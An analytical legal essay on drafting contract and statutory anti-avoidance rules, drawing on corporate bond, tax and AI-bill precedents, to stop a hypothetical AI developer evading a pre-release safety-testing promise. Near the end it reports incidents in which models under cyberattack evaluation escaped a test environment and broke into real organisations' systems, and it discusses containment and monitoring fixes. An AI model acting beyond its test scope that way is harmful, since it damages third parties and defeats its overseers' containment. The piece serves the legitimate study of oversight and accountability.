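| Cash and other liquid assets | Sharon Steel | 17% | – |

Sharon Steel also agreed to take over UV's bonds, some of which paid as little as 5⅜% interest. This was cheap borrowing by late 1979, so Sharon wanted to keep the bonds in place and the bondholders wanted their money back.

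Sharon argued that it had bought "all" of UV's assets because on 26 November it had bought everything UV owned. The court replied that this reading was self-defeating. Sharon would have a point if the cash from the earlier sales did not replace the businesses UV had sold. But if cash counted as an asset, UV still had all its assets even after selling to Sharon, because it held the money Sharon had paid.

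The court looked instead at the clause's purpose, which was to leave borrowers free to sell their businesses while assuring lenders that most of the assets behind their loan would stay together. On Sharon's reading, a borrower could sell its best businesses, pay the proceeds to its shareholders, and leave the lenders with whoever bought the remainder. The court therefore compared what Sharon had received with the assets UV owned when UV adopted the plan. Sharon had received only 51% of those assets, and the court did not consider the case close. UV had to repay the bonds at once, with a premium for early repayment.

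### Liberty Media's four spin-offs

Almost thirty years later, bondholders tried to use this decision against Liberty Media, a US company with interests in cable television. Liberty had spun off three groups of businesses by giving its shareholders shares in them, and planned to spin off a fourth. The four were equal to 19%, 10%, 23% and 15% of Liberty's assets in March 2004, or 67% altogether. The bondholders had a claim only against what was left. Their contract barred Liberty from disposing of substantially all its assets unless the recipient took on the debt, and it mentioned a "series of transactions".

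The trial judge in Delaware applied all three step-transaction tests and found that none justified treating Liberty's spin-offs as one transaction. No contract tied one spin-off to another, each made business sense on its own, and years separated most of them. The judge also found no overall plan to strip the company of its assets, although its chairman, John Malone, had called the first spin-off "the first shoe to drop". Liberty had often tried to keep or expand a business and had spun it off only when partners or a lack of financing prevented this.

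In *Bank of New York Mellon Trust Co. v. Liberty Media Corp* (2011), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision, relying mainly on *Sharon Steel*. The court did not think the words "series of transactions" widened the clause, because lawyers had added them to standard bond contracts only to reflect that case. It reasoned that lenders who wanted more protection should have negotiated a separate term. Neither court decided whether 67% would have been "substantially all".

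UV had a formal plan and finished selling within a year, while Liberty had no such plan and its transactions took about seven years. But a court may decline to combine even deals made close together. In 2000 the chemicals company Dexter agreed to sell two of its three main businesses and, within a week, received an offer for the rest. A federal court in Connecticut declined to combine the deals because Dexter had not arranged the last one when it agreed to the others. The trial judge in the Liberty case thought this reasoning too narrow, since UV had also lacked buyers for much of its business when it adopted its plan.

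### Contracts and their wording

Courts may have less reason to look past form in a contract dispute than in a tax case. A tax statute would fail in its purpose if people could avoid it with paperwork, but the parties to a contract chose its words, and either could have asked for more. Sharon Steel made a version of this argument about the tax cases. The Second Circuit answered that "all or substantially all" means little in either a statute or a bond until a court knows what the phrase is meant to protect.

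Later decisions have been less favorable to lenders. In *Bank of New York v. Tyco International Group* (2008), a parent company took over its subsidiary's debt and then distributed about 63.4% of the subsidiary's original assets to shareholders, according to LSD.Law's case summary. The court held that *Sharon Steel* did not apply. In 2020, a court ruled that the drilling company Transocean had not triggered its successor clause by moving assets between its own subsidiaries. Cleary Gottlieb's *SDNY Rules Transocean's Internal Restructuring Does Not Violate Notes Indenture* (2020) warns bondholders that such clauses may not protect them when assets stay within a corporate group.

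The objection is therefore about half right, because courts consider purpose when a contract's wording is open to interpretation but are unlikely to add a protection that the parties could have negotiated. Alder's investor is also in a weaker position than a bondholder, because judges know what a standard bond clause is for, while a promise about AI testing has no accepted commercial meaning. The investor should make sure the contract states its purpose and specifies exactly which transfers to add together.

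The tax cases are a better guide when the duty comes from a statute. Under SB 53, for example, California's attorney general could cite *Gregory* against a developer that created an empty company only to stay below the revenue threshold. A spin-off like Rowan, which trains a real model, would be much harder to challenge.

### Alder's four transfers

Suppose Alder's contract forbids it to transfer "all or substantially all of the work" to anyone who has not accepted the testing rule. The contract does not mention a series of transfers. Between 2027 and 2029 Alder deals with one recipient, Elm:

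| Date | Transfer to Elm | Share of the work | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Licence to the training code | 10% | 10% |
| 1 September 2027 | Twelve engineers | 20% | 30% |
| 1 April 2028 | Lease on computing | 25% | 55% |
| 15 January 2029 | Copy of the weights | 35% | 90% |

The binding-commitment test would combine the transfers only if someone was bound to make the later ones in February 2027. Alder and Elm can easily avoid this by having Elm take an option on each part. Missouri Southern State University's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* describes a case in which a land trust had options on three parcels of land and depended on money from Congress to buy them. The Tax Court refused to combine the sales because the trust did not have to buy all three.

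The transfers would probably fail the interdependence test too. Elm could use the code to train other models, and the engineers would be valuable to almost any AI company. A court might at least combine the last two transfers, which make up 60% of the work, if Elm had leased machines set up only to run Alder's model.

Under the end-result test, the result depends on what Alder planned and when. If its directors approved all four transfers in January 2027, a court could count the full 90%. If they did not decide to give up the model until March 2028, a court following *Sharon Steel* would start counting from that date and leave out the code and the engineers. If each deal was a separate response to a shortage of money, Alder would resemble Liberty, and the largest transfer, counted on its own, would be 35%.

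The investor would have to prove the plan from Alder's own records, probably after Elm already had the weights. Alder could also say that it had transferred very little, because it still owned the code and kept a copy of the weights. The court could measure what had left UV because UV had sold its electrical business, but for Alder the useful measure is what Elm has gained.

### An aggregation clause

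An aggregation clause makes the contract itself add the transfers together, so that the investor does not have to prove a plan. It usually has a look-back period, which sets how far back to count. Alder's could read:

> The purpose of this clause is to keep the Testing Rule in force for the Work, whoever holds it.
> (a) "Transfer" means a sale, lease, licence or copy of Alder's code, computing or model weights, or the hiring of its technical staff. It does not include ordinary customer access to a released model.
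> (b) Transfers to one person, companies under common control with it, and anyone acting together with them count as one if they occur within any 36-month period, whether or not anyone planned them together. Earlier Transfers also count if they were part of the same plan.
> (c) Alder will not make a Transfer that brings the total to 40% or more of the Work until the recipient has agreed in writing to follow the Testing Rule.
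> (d) The schedule to this contract sets the share of the Work that each Transfer represents, even if Alder keeps a copy.

The computing lease would bring Elm's total to 55%, so Alder would need Elm's signature by 1 April 2028, more than nine months before Elm received the weights. The successor definition suggested earlier would also apply to Elm, but perhaps not until it received the weights. If Elm stopped after the lease and trained its own version of the model, that definition might never apply.

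Alder cannot stop its engineers from resigning, so their move would not breach the clause. It would still count towards the total, leaving Alder less room for the transfers it controls.

The look-back period has to be longer than the gaps between transfers. With a six-month period, the clause would never have applied to Elm, whose transfers were at least seven months apart. Treasury regulations presume that some transfers between a partnership and its partners are linked if they occur within two years of each other, but the taxpayer can try to prove otherwise.

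A patient recipient could wait out even a three-year period. But waiting would hurt Elm more than it would hurt the buyer of a brass factory, since a frontier model may be obsolete by then. A long period also places a fairly small burden on an honest recipient. If the clause combines two unrelated deals, the recipient has to accept a testing rule, whereas UV had to repay all its bonds when a court combined its sales.

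The schedule of percentages would be difficult to negotiate. Even with audited figures for each of UV's businesses, the court got different results depending on the measure. Sharon had bought 51% of the assets, but the businesses it bought earned only 13% of the operating profit. Alder's balance sheet would not show what twelve engineers were worth. Fixing the percentages in advance, perhaps based on the proportion of technical staff who leave, would be crude but would avoid an argument in the middle of a sale. Alder should also have to send a record of each transfer, as it happens, to the Safety Trustee, the nonprofit that can enforce the promise.

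The clause would do little if Alder divided the work among several unconnected recipients. One could license the code, a second could hire the engineers and a third could lease the computing, and none would reach 40%. That may be acceptable while they stay apart, because none has everything it needs to continue Alder's work. But if they later merged, the clause would not block the merger, because Alder would be transferring nothing further. Alder would therefore have to make each recipient promise in the original deal to accept the testing rule before combining what it received with the rest.

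## General anti-avoidance rules

The aggregation clause drafted for Alder adds up transfers over 36 months, and the change-of-control trigger applies at 25% of the votes. A careful lawyer could plan around both numbers. A general anti-avoidance rule is meant for plans that the drafters didn't foresee. It denies people the benefit of an arrangement that follows the wording of an obligation but defeats its purpose.

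A general anti-avoidance rule describes avoidance without naming particular manoeuvres, unlike a specific rule such as a J.Crew blocker, which forbids transfers of trademarks to unrestricted subsidiaries. A legislature enacts a general rule, or the parties to a contract agree to it, whereas judges develop doctrines such as the one they use to combine linked steps. The difference matters for Alder because Delaware's courts would not give Liberty Media's lenders a protection they had failed to negotiate. US law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, but Delaware judges use it sparingly.

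### Canada's three questions

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) traces the Canadian rule to a long contest between Parliament and tax planners. Each time Parliament closed a loophole, the new wording created others. In 1985–86 corporate tax revenue was C$1.2 billion below the forecast, largely because companies had found unexpected uses for old losses. Parliament enacted the general rule in 1988, as section 245 of the Income Tax Act. A court applying it asks three questions:

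1. Did the taxpayer get a tax benefit?
2. Did the benefit come from an avoidance transaction? Until 2024 this meant a transaction without a genuine non-tax purpose as its primary purpose.
3. Was the transaction abusive, meaning that its result frustrated the purpose of the provisions the taxpayer relied on?

The taxpayer has to show that there was no benefit or that the transaction had a genuine purpose. The government has to prove abuse, and the abuse must be clear. Someone who moves savings into a tax-free account gets a benefit and does it for tax reasons, but the transfer isn't abuse because Parliament created the account for that use.

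### How Matco got the equivalent of control

Canadian companies can deduct past losses from later profits, and *Deans Knight* concerned a limit on this right. If someone acquires control of the company, it loses the right unless it carries on the same or a similar business. Courts had long held that "control" here means enough votes to elect most of the board.

Forbes Medi-Tech, a drug research company in British Columbia, had about C$90 million of unused losses and tax credits and, by November 2007, cash for only six months. In 2008 it signed an agreement with Matco, a venture capital firm:

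- Forbes moved its assets and debts to a new parent company, which left a shell with nothing but its tax deductions.
- Matco paid about C$3 million for a debt that it could convert into 35% of the shell's votes and all its non-voting shares, or 79% of the equity.
- The parent kept the other 65% of the votes. Matco guaranteed it at least C$800,000 for them, even if it never sold.
- The shell could not issue shares, pay dividends or sign contracts without Matco's consent. Its only permitted activity was to consider a new business that Matco would find.

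Matco's managing director also bought 100 shares through a holding company that did not sign the agreement. If every shareholder had signed, the agreement could have counted as a unanimous shareholder agreement, which would have given Matco control in law.

Matco then found an investment firm that wanted to buy corporate debt. The shell took the name Deans Knight, raised C$100 million from the public in March 2009, and deducted nearly C$65 million of the old losses and credits from its new profits. Without the deductions, its tax bill would have been about C$21.6 million, according to Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023).

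The Tax Court accepted that nobody had acquired control and found no abuse, because it thought the company had acted freely. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by seven votes to one.

Justice Malcolm Rowe, for the majority, distinguished the reason for the provision from the test Parliament chose to implement it. Parliament used majority voting control as the test because it wanted to stop unrelated parties from acquiring companies to use their losses against the profits of a different business. The lower courts had described the provision's purpose as preventing "effective" or "actual" control. Rowe thought this merely replaced one test with another, so he compared the outcome with the reason for the provision. The company had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and Matco had obtained the "functional equivalent" of control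 by contract. The company could refuse the business Matco found, but its parent would then lose the guaranteed C$800,000.

Justice Suzanne Côté argued in dissent that Parliament had chosen a narrower test of control here than it had used elsewhere in the same Act. In her view, the rule should not punish taxpayers for "walking through a door that Parliament intentionally left open". In 2021 the court had refused to apply the rule to investors who used Luxembourg companies to benefit from a tax treaty. Rowe distinguished that case because Canada had wanted to attract the investment, whereas Parliament had repeatedly tried to stop the trade in losses.

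The majority is more persuasive about Matco, because one purpose of buying the 100 shares was to keep the agreement outside the legal definition of control. But Côté's argument is a serious one for contracts, because if Alder and its investor choose a 25% trigger, a buyer can reasonably assume they meant the clause not to apply at 24%.

### The 2024 amendments

The tax authority had won some cases under the rule and lost others. Vern Krishna's *GAAR and The Westminster Principle* attributes the 2024 amendments to the finance department's frustration with this record.

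The most important change was to the second question. Under the old text (Department of Justice Canada, 2022), a transaction fell outside the rule if its purposes were "primarily" genuine ones other than the tax benefit. Now the rule can apply if the benefit was one of the main purposes. Previously, a taxpayer who lost generally owed only the tax and interest. Parliament added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit, which taxpayers can avoid by disclosing the transaction in advance. It also gave the tax authority three more years to reassess undisclosed transactions.

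A new subsection in the Department of Justice Canada's text treats it as a sign of abuse when a transaction is "significantly lacking in economic substance". Canadian Accountant criticizes the legislation for listing factors without defining the term. The change may have little practical effect in familiar cases. Ton-That (2024), in *2024-1008251I7 IC 88-2 and new GAAR*, an internal Canada Revenue Agency document, concluded that all the examples in the agency's published guidance would have the same outcome under the new rule.

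For Alder, the change in the purpose test would matter more than economic substance. Selling weights to Birch has real economic effects, and Alder's primary purpose would probably be to raise money. That purpose could protect the sale under the old test even if Alder also wanted to escape the outside evaluation, but it would not under the new one.

### The UK's double reasonableness test

The UK's rule, in the Finance Act 2013, also applies if a tax advantage was one of the main purposes, but its test of abuse is more lenient. An arrangement is abusive only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax provisions. Lawyers call this double reasonableness. A judge who finds the arrangement unreasonable must still rule for the taxpayer if a sensible person could disagree.

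The tax authority must ask an independent advisory panel for an opinion before it uses the rule. Three panel members consider the arrangement and may disagree. Their opinion does not bind the authority, but a court or tribunal must take it into account. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel found that a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion was not a reasonable course of action.

The panel would be more useful to Alder than the double reasonableness test. That test protects citizens from paying tax that no clear law requires, so it makes sense to resolve doubts in their favour. If a panel wrongly found that Alder had avoided its testing rule, Alder would usually have to pay for an evaluation and wait for the results, but wrongly clearing Alder could let a dangerous model reach the public.

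### Splitting a service in the EU

Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act (2022) prevents companies from avoiding the Act's size thresholds. The Act places special duties on large online platforms, and one of its thresholds is 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around the thresholds. If it does, the European Commission can still designate it as a large platform.

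Besides its fairly specific ban on splitting, Article 13 contains a broader rule. A company designated by the Commission may not undermine its main duties by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means, including interface design.

Rowan, the research company, probably escapes California's "large" category for nineteen months after Alder spins it off. If SB 53 had a similar article banning companies from splitting to get below the threshold, the attorney general could ask a court to treat Rowan as large for that whole period. The attorney general would still have to show that Alder created Rowan for that purpose, which would be difficult if Rowan's investors had wanted a separate company for ordinary reasons.

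### Corporate formalities in two AI bills

Two US state bills on frontier AI contained an anti-avoidance clause with a narrower aim. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing mass casualties and comparable harms. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. AGORA's copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), has almost the same clause as the RAISE bill introduced in the New York State Assembly in 2025.

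Both directed courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had "purposely and unreasonably" structured themselves to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure would frustrate a court order or the recovery of penalties or damages.

Suppose Alder's group spent $400 million on computing to train its frontier models and moved the riskiest one to a subsidiary with assets of $1 million. Under the New York bill as introduced, the penalty for a first violation could have reached 5% of the computing cost, or $20 million. If the subsidiary could pay only $1 million and the state proved both conditions, the state could have collected the other $19 million from Alder.

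Courts can already do something similar by piercing the corporate veil. California courts usually ask whether the companies lack real separateness and whether treating them as separate would lead to an unjust result. Advocate Magazine's *Piercing the corporate veil to collect damages* explains that a claimant doesn't have to prove actual fraud. Plaintiff Magazine's *Using the Single-Enterprise Doctrine to hold sister corporations liable* lists factors for sister companies, including concentrating assets in one company and liabilities in another.

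The AI bills would have let a state pierce the corporate veil without showing that Alder and its subsidiary mixed their money or ignored their separate boards. But they would have also required the state to prove a deliberate attempt to limit liability. SB 1047 left the existing doctrine available as an alternative.

Not all legislatures agree that courts should have more of this power. In 2024 Louisiana restricted its use between affiliated businesses. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024) notes that the list of factors courts had relied on included many lawful and common features of corporate groups.

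The current text of New York's Act, from the New York State Senate, has no clause on corporate formalities. It counts affiliates' revenue but does not make affiliates pay the developer's penalties. The Act preserves remedies under existing law, so the attorney general could still try to pierce the corporate veil. A large developer may argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

Even if New York had kept the clause, it would have dealt with only part of the problem Alder poses. The clause helps a state collect after a violation, but a company that restructures so that no duty applies commits no violation. The clause also would not cover Birch, because Birch is not affiliated with Alder.

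### A clause for Alder

The clauses suggested so far for Alder cover transfers of weights, code, staff and computing. None clearly covers distillation, which Anthropic's ownership test was partly meant to prevent. Suppose Elm pays Alder $50 million for unlimited access to Alder's untested model, trains its own model on the answers, and releases it without an outside evaluation. Alder keeps its weights and engineers and receives a share of Elm's revenue.

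A specific rule could close this gap. The New York bill as introduced treated a model distilled from a large enough frontier model as a frontier model itself. But someone would have to think of each method in advance. A general clause for Alder could read:

> The Testing Rule is meant to protect the public from dangerous models by having someone with no stake in a release check the safeguards first. It does not restrict Alder's use of a model for its own research.
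> (a) Alder will not take part in an Avoidance Arrangement.
> (b) An Avoidance Arrangement is an arrangement that
> (i) lets any person release a Covered Model without an evaluation that Alder would have needed to release it;
> (ii) has avoiding that evaluation as one of its main purposes; and
> (iii) clearly defeats the purpose stated above.
> (c) The Safety Trustee must prove (b)(i) and (b)(iii), and Alder must disprove (b)(ii).
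> (d) Three people independent of Alder, its investors and the Safety Trustee will decide any dispute within 30 days. Alder will suspend the arrangement until they decide.
> (e) Alder may ask them to approve an arrangement in advance. Their approval protects the arrangement if Alder disclosed the relevant facts.
> (f) If they find an Avoidance Arrangement, Alder will stop taking part in it until everyone who receives a Covered Model, or help in building one, has agreed in writing to follow the Testing Rule.

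The deal with Elm meets the first condition if Elm's model is above Alder's capability threshold. The unlimited access and the revenue share suggest that Alder expected Elm to release a competing model, so Alder would need good evidence of another purpose. The result defeats the stated purpose because the public gets a model with much the same abilities and no independent party has checked it. Alder would have to cut off Elm's access until Elm accepted the rule.

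The clause binds Alder but not Elm. If Elm had already collected enough answers to train its model, cutting off access would achieve little. Alder's access contracts should therefore forbid customers from training models on its outputs, with the general clause as a backup.

### Uncertainty and honest deals

Critics of *Deans Knight* mostly object that the rule is too vague to plan around. The company's lawyer complained of a "mountain of uncertainty", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Decision deals with Income Tax Act provision*. Ding (2023), in *Blurred Lines*, sees the decision as a move towards a "results-driven" rule. But Suarez, Goldbach and Egberts, in *Deans Knight the case for rethinking GAAR amendments*, argue that the court refused to lower the threshold below voting control. Their reading is hard to reconcile with Rowe's statement that voting control was a means and not the purpose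 itself.

Rowe accepted that a general rule brings some uncertainty, but said this one affects few people, mostly those with expert advisers who can judge the risk. Deans Knight had warned investors in its prospectus that the tax authority might successfully challenge the deductions. York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023) concludes that the rule will probably apply when a taxpayer achieves the functional equivalent of what a provision is meant to prevent.

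This reply works even better for Alder, which makes few deals large enough to matter and can ask for approval in advance. A university that wants access to the untested model to study its flaws could have an answer within weeks. The extra step might still deter a cautious partner, but even if the panel ruled against the arrangement, the partner could usually continue by accepting the testing rule.

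### Proving purpose and choosing the judge

A company rarely writes down that it wants to avoid a safety test, and its lawyers will advise it not to. Canada's general anti-avoidance rule addresses the same problem in tax by making the taxpayer, who has the records, prove a genuine purpose. David Dodge, a finance department official when Canada introduced the rule, wrote in 1988 that "misuse or abuse" could not practically be its basis. He wanted it to rest on a test of non-tax purpose, with the aims of the legislation available as a defence (quoted in Canadian Chamber of Commerce, *GAAR Submission May 3*, 2023). In practice, abuse has been the most disputed issue in court.

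Alder's clause divides the burden of proof for purpose and abuse the same way Canada's rule does. The Safety Trustee should also have a right to see the contracts and board papers, or Alder could meet its burden with a selective account of its motives.

The decision-maker needs to be independent of both sides. Alder's directors would be judging their own deal, and a Safety Trustee that decided its own complaint would be little better. An arbitration body could appoint a panel with at least one member who understands how companies build and share models. Alder should pay the fees into a fund in advance so that it cannot delay a case by withholding money.

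Speed matters more here than in tax. The Supreme Court ruled on Deans Knight 14 years after the company raised its money, and the government could still collect the tax, but nobody can recall a model that people have already copied. The 30-day limit and the suspension are therefore essential, though they give the Safety Trustee some power to delay a deal by filing a weak complaint. The panel could reduce that power by dismissing obviously weak complaints within a few days.

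### Stating what the promise is for

A court can look for the purpose of a tax provision in parliamentary debates, earlier versions and related sections, as Rowe did in citing a finance minister's speech from 1963. Alder's promise is one sentence long and has no such history. Unless the contract states a purpose, a panel would have to guess whether the promise was meant to protect the public, reassure customers or help Alder sell its products.

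The purpose is hard to state well. If the contract gave it as "ensuring that Alder does not release an untested model", the purpose would only repeat the promise, and Elm's release would not defeat it. But "making AI safe" would be so broad that the panel could object to almost any deal. The wording suggested above refers to a particular danger and to the reason for using an outsider.

The contract should also list what the parties deliberately left out, which would answer much of Côté's objection. Alder's promise covers release but not internal research, and the draft clause keeps that limit. If the investor also wants untested internal use to count as abuse, it should negotiate a broader testing rule. Otherwise Alder could fairly reply that the investor had agreed to allow such use.

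## Passing obligations to contractors, cloud partners and joint ventures

Alder may need a cloud company to run its model, a reseller to find customers, or a specialist to test it. An anti-avoidance rule would rarely apply to these ordinary arrangements, because Alder would not be using them to avoid its obligations. But any of these companies could still expose the public to an untested model.

### A chain of separate contracts

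Suppose Alder has made its testing promise to an investor. It hires Cedar, its cloud supplier, to run the new model for Alder's own researchers. Cedar stores part of the system with Hazel, a data-centre operator. Alder's promise does not bind Cedar or Hazel, because neither made it. If Cedar opened the model to its customers early, the investor could sue only Alder, and Alder could reply that it had released nothing.

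A flow-down clause requires Alder to make its contractors accept the same duty. It works through separate contracts, one between Alder and Cedar and another between Cedar and Hazel. If Hazel breached the duty, Cedar could sue Hazel, Alder could sue Cedar, and the investor could sue Alder. But if Cedar forgot to include the duty in its contract with Hazel, Hazel would not be bound by it.

Drafters therefore require subcontractors to pass the clause on as well. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2013), a set of US military purchasing rules, has a clause that contractors must put into their information technology subcontracts, "including this paragraph (e)". Paragraph (e) is the instruction to pass the clause on, so each subcontractor must put it into its own subcontracts.

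### Defence, data protection and health privacy

DFARS 252.204-7012, the best-known cybersecurity clause in those purchasing rules, requires defence contractors to protect certain sensitive but unclassified information and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* explains that contractors must include the clause in subcontracts that involve this information or operationally critical support. They may change only the parties' names in it. Subcontractors also report incidents directly to the department, so it doesn't have to wait for reports to pass through several companies.

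The clause does not apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial items. A similar exemption would be dangerous for Alder, because Cedar could describe hosting as a standard product.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds liability for other companies' failures. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data for the controller. DeepMind was the processor when it handled the Royal Free's patient records. Under Article 28(4), a processor that hires another processor must impose the same data protection obligations on it, and remains "fully liable" to the controller if the second processor fails to meet them. Under a similar rule, Cedar could not avoid liability by blaming Hazel, so it would have a reason to choose Hazel carefully. The GDPR also lets people claim compensation directly from a processor that harms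 them by breaking its own duties.

Under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the regulator can act against a hospital's contractors, called business associates, and their subcontractors. A 2013 rule made both directly liable for violating security requirements and some privacy requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final HIPAA Rules Clarifies Direct Liability of Business Associates and Subcontractors* (2013). Jones Day's *HHS Releases Guidance on Direct Liability for Business Associates Under HIPAA* (2019) notes that a company can be a business associate, and so be liable, without having signed an agreement with the hospital. The National Law Review adds that a business associate is also liable if it fails to sign the required agreement with a subcontractor or to take reasonable steps to address a subcontractor's material breach.

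The penalties can still be small. Mondaq's *OCR Clarifies Direct Liability For Business Associates Under HIPAA* describes a 2019 settlement in which a medical records company paid $100,000 after hackers gained access to the records of about 3.5 million people. The company had not properly assessed its security risks. The payment came to about three cents per person, and HIPAA gave those people no right to sue.

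### A flow-down clause for Alder

Alder can copy the defence and GDPR rules by contract, but only a legislature can give a regulator direct power over Cedar and Hazel. The state laws on frontier AI generally place no duties on a company that only hosts a model. The closest substitute is a direct agreement with the Safety Trustee, the nonprofit that can enforce Alder's promise:

> Alder will not let a Contractor hold, run, sell or test a Covered Model until the Contractor has agreed in writing with Alder and the Safety Trustee:
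> (a) to give access only as Alder instructs, and to refuse any instruction to release the model before the Evaluator has confirmed its safeguards;
> (b) to let the Safety Trustee inspect the relevant records and systems, and to report any breach to it within 72 hours;
> (c) to put these terms, including this paragraph, into every subcontract for the model, changing only the parties' names and making the Safety Trustee a party; and
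> (d) to answer for its subcontractors' breaches as if they were its own.

If Cedar planned to open the model early, the Safety Trustee could ask a court to stop Cedar directly. Paragraph (a) also protects the promise from Alder. If a new owner took over and told Cedar to release the model without the evaluation, Cedar would have to refuse.

### What Alder can and cannot hand over

Contractors do different work, so each needs somewhat different duties.

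| Recipient | Duties that can pass | What Alder should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Securing the weights, blocking outside access, keeping logs, deleting copies when the contract ends | Deciding who may use the model and when |
| Reseller | Imposing usage rules on customers, checking who they are, cutting off violators | Writing the rules and deciding when sales begin |
| Outside evaluator | Containing the model during tests, monitoring it, keeping records | Fixing the safeguards and deciding whether to release |
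| Joint venture | Following the whole testing rule for models it trains with Alder's help | Deciding whether to supply weights, code, staff or computing |

Alder should keep the decision to release its own model, because a reseller earns money from an early release but has no public promise to keep. Alder's promise should also treat a release by any contractor as a release by Alder, so that neither company can blame the other.

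The evaluator should not make the decision either. It can confirm that the safeguards work, but Alder may know of other reasons to wait, such as a recent security breach. Alder also cannot transfer its statutory duties by contract. If a consultant wrote Alder's transparency report, California's attorney general could still penalise Alder for a false statement in it.

The joint venture differs from the other three because it trains and releases its own model. Alder can refuse to help the venture until it signs the agreement, whether or not Alder's 49% stake makes the venture an affiliate. But the partner with 51% could later tell the venture to ignore the agreement, so the partner should sign too. The venture's founding agreement should also prohibit it from releasing the model until the evaluator has confirmed the safeguards.

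### Resellers and a very large customer

A developer can impose its usage rules on a reseller's customers by having the reseller put the rules in its own contracts or by having each customer accept the developer's terms directly. Amazon has required customers of its Bedrock cloud platform to accept Anthropic's terms before using Anthropic's models. Microsoft has applied its own code of conduct to customers using OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud.

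Alder would be safer if customers accepted its rules directly, because it could then enforce them itself. Otherwise it would depend on a reseller that loses revenue whenever it cuts off a customer. Agreements between developers and large cloud companies are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what a reseller owes a developer for ignoring violations.

A powerful customer can also impose terms. On 19 October 2026, a new clause on large language models took effect at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause overrides a contractor's commercial agreements. If a reseller sold Alder's model to a federal agency, Alder's usage rules might not apply where they conflicted with the clause. An earlier draft would also have let the government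 use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that the GSA dropped that licence in June.

The flow-down rules were also disputed. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft passed duties through the whole supply chain, including to companies outside the main contract. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A contractor can use such a model without dealing with its developer, so there may be no subcontract to put the duties in.

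An Nvidia executive quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* argued, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA's final clause largely takes this approach and passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible even for a model it doesn't control, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

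The GSA's approach suits a clause meant to protect data. Alder's promise concerns a dangerous model, so its duties have to apply to anyone who holds the weights or has access to the model. If Alder copied the GSA's wording, the clause would not apply to Hazel when Hazel stored the weights but no customer data.

### When a contractor's tests reached real companies

Several developers hired Irregular, a security company, to test how well their models could carry out cyberattacks in simulated networks. Some of the models reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were involved, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

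Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected. The company wrote that both sides had missed checks that could have prevented the incidents, and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This statement about the fixes does not settle who was legally liable.

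In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor Irregular traces its customers' public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. It says it will work with customers to document and agree on each test's setup, assumptions and parameters.

Irregular ran the environment, so the company was best placed to seal it and to check that no simulated target shared a name with a real one. The developers had chosen to test models with reduced safeguards, so they had good reason to verify the environment before the tests began. Both sides could have monitored the tests. The contract should give the evaluator its own containment duties and name the company that makes the final check. A clause that only repeated a developer's promise about release would not have helped, because nobody had released a model.

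The organisations whose systems the models entered had no contract with Irregular and, as far as these statements show, none with the developers about the tests. Without one, they would probably have to sue for negligence or under computer-misuse law. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that significant questions about legal liability remained unanswered.

Timing also matters when one contractor serves several developers. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it of an incident two days later. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that most incident clauses cover only the customer's own test. It recommends requiring the evaluator to warn every customer whose tests used a defective environment, even if someone else's test revealed the defect. Customers should also be able to have their past tests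 checked, which requires a dated record of each one.

OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, monitoring and incident notices. Anthropic went further in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should normally block internet access, verify the block before each evaluation, and monitor the model so that they can end a test that exceeds its scope. Anthropic said it was following the same practices internally. Asking testers to commit to them is a form of flow-down, but the published version specifies no penalty for a breach and no right of inspection.

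Stricter terms can also make an evaluator less independent. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. If Alder alone could dismiss its evaluator for a containment failure, it could use a minor mistake to get rid of a critic. The Safety Trustee should decide whether a breach justifies replacing the evaluator.

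### Dilution, inspection and bargaining power

A duty can weaken each time a company rewrites it for the next contract. Suppose Alder tells Cedar that nobody outside Alder may use the model. Cedar's contract with Hazel forbids "commercial access", and Hazel's contract with a maintenance firm forbids only a "public launch". The maintenance firm could let a few friends try the model without breaking its contract. Alder's clause prevents this by requiring every contract to use the same wording, as the defence clause does.

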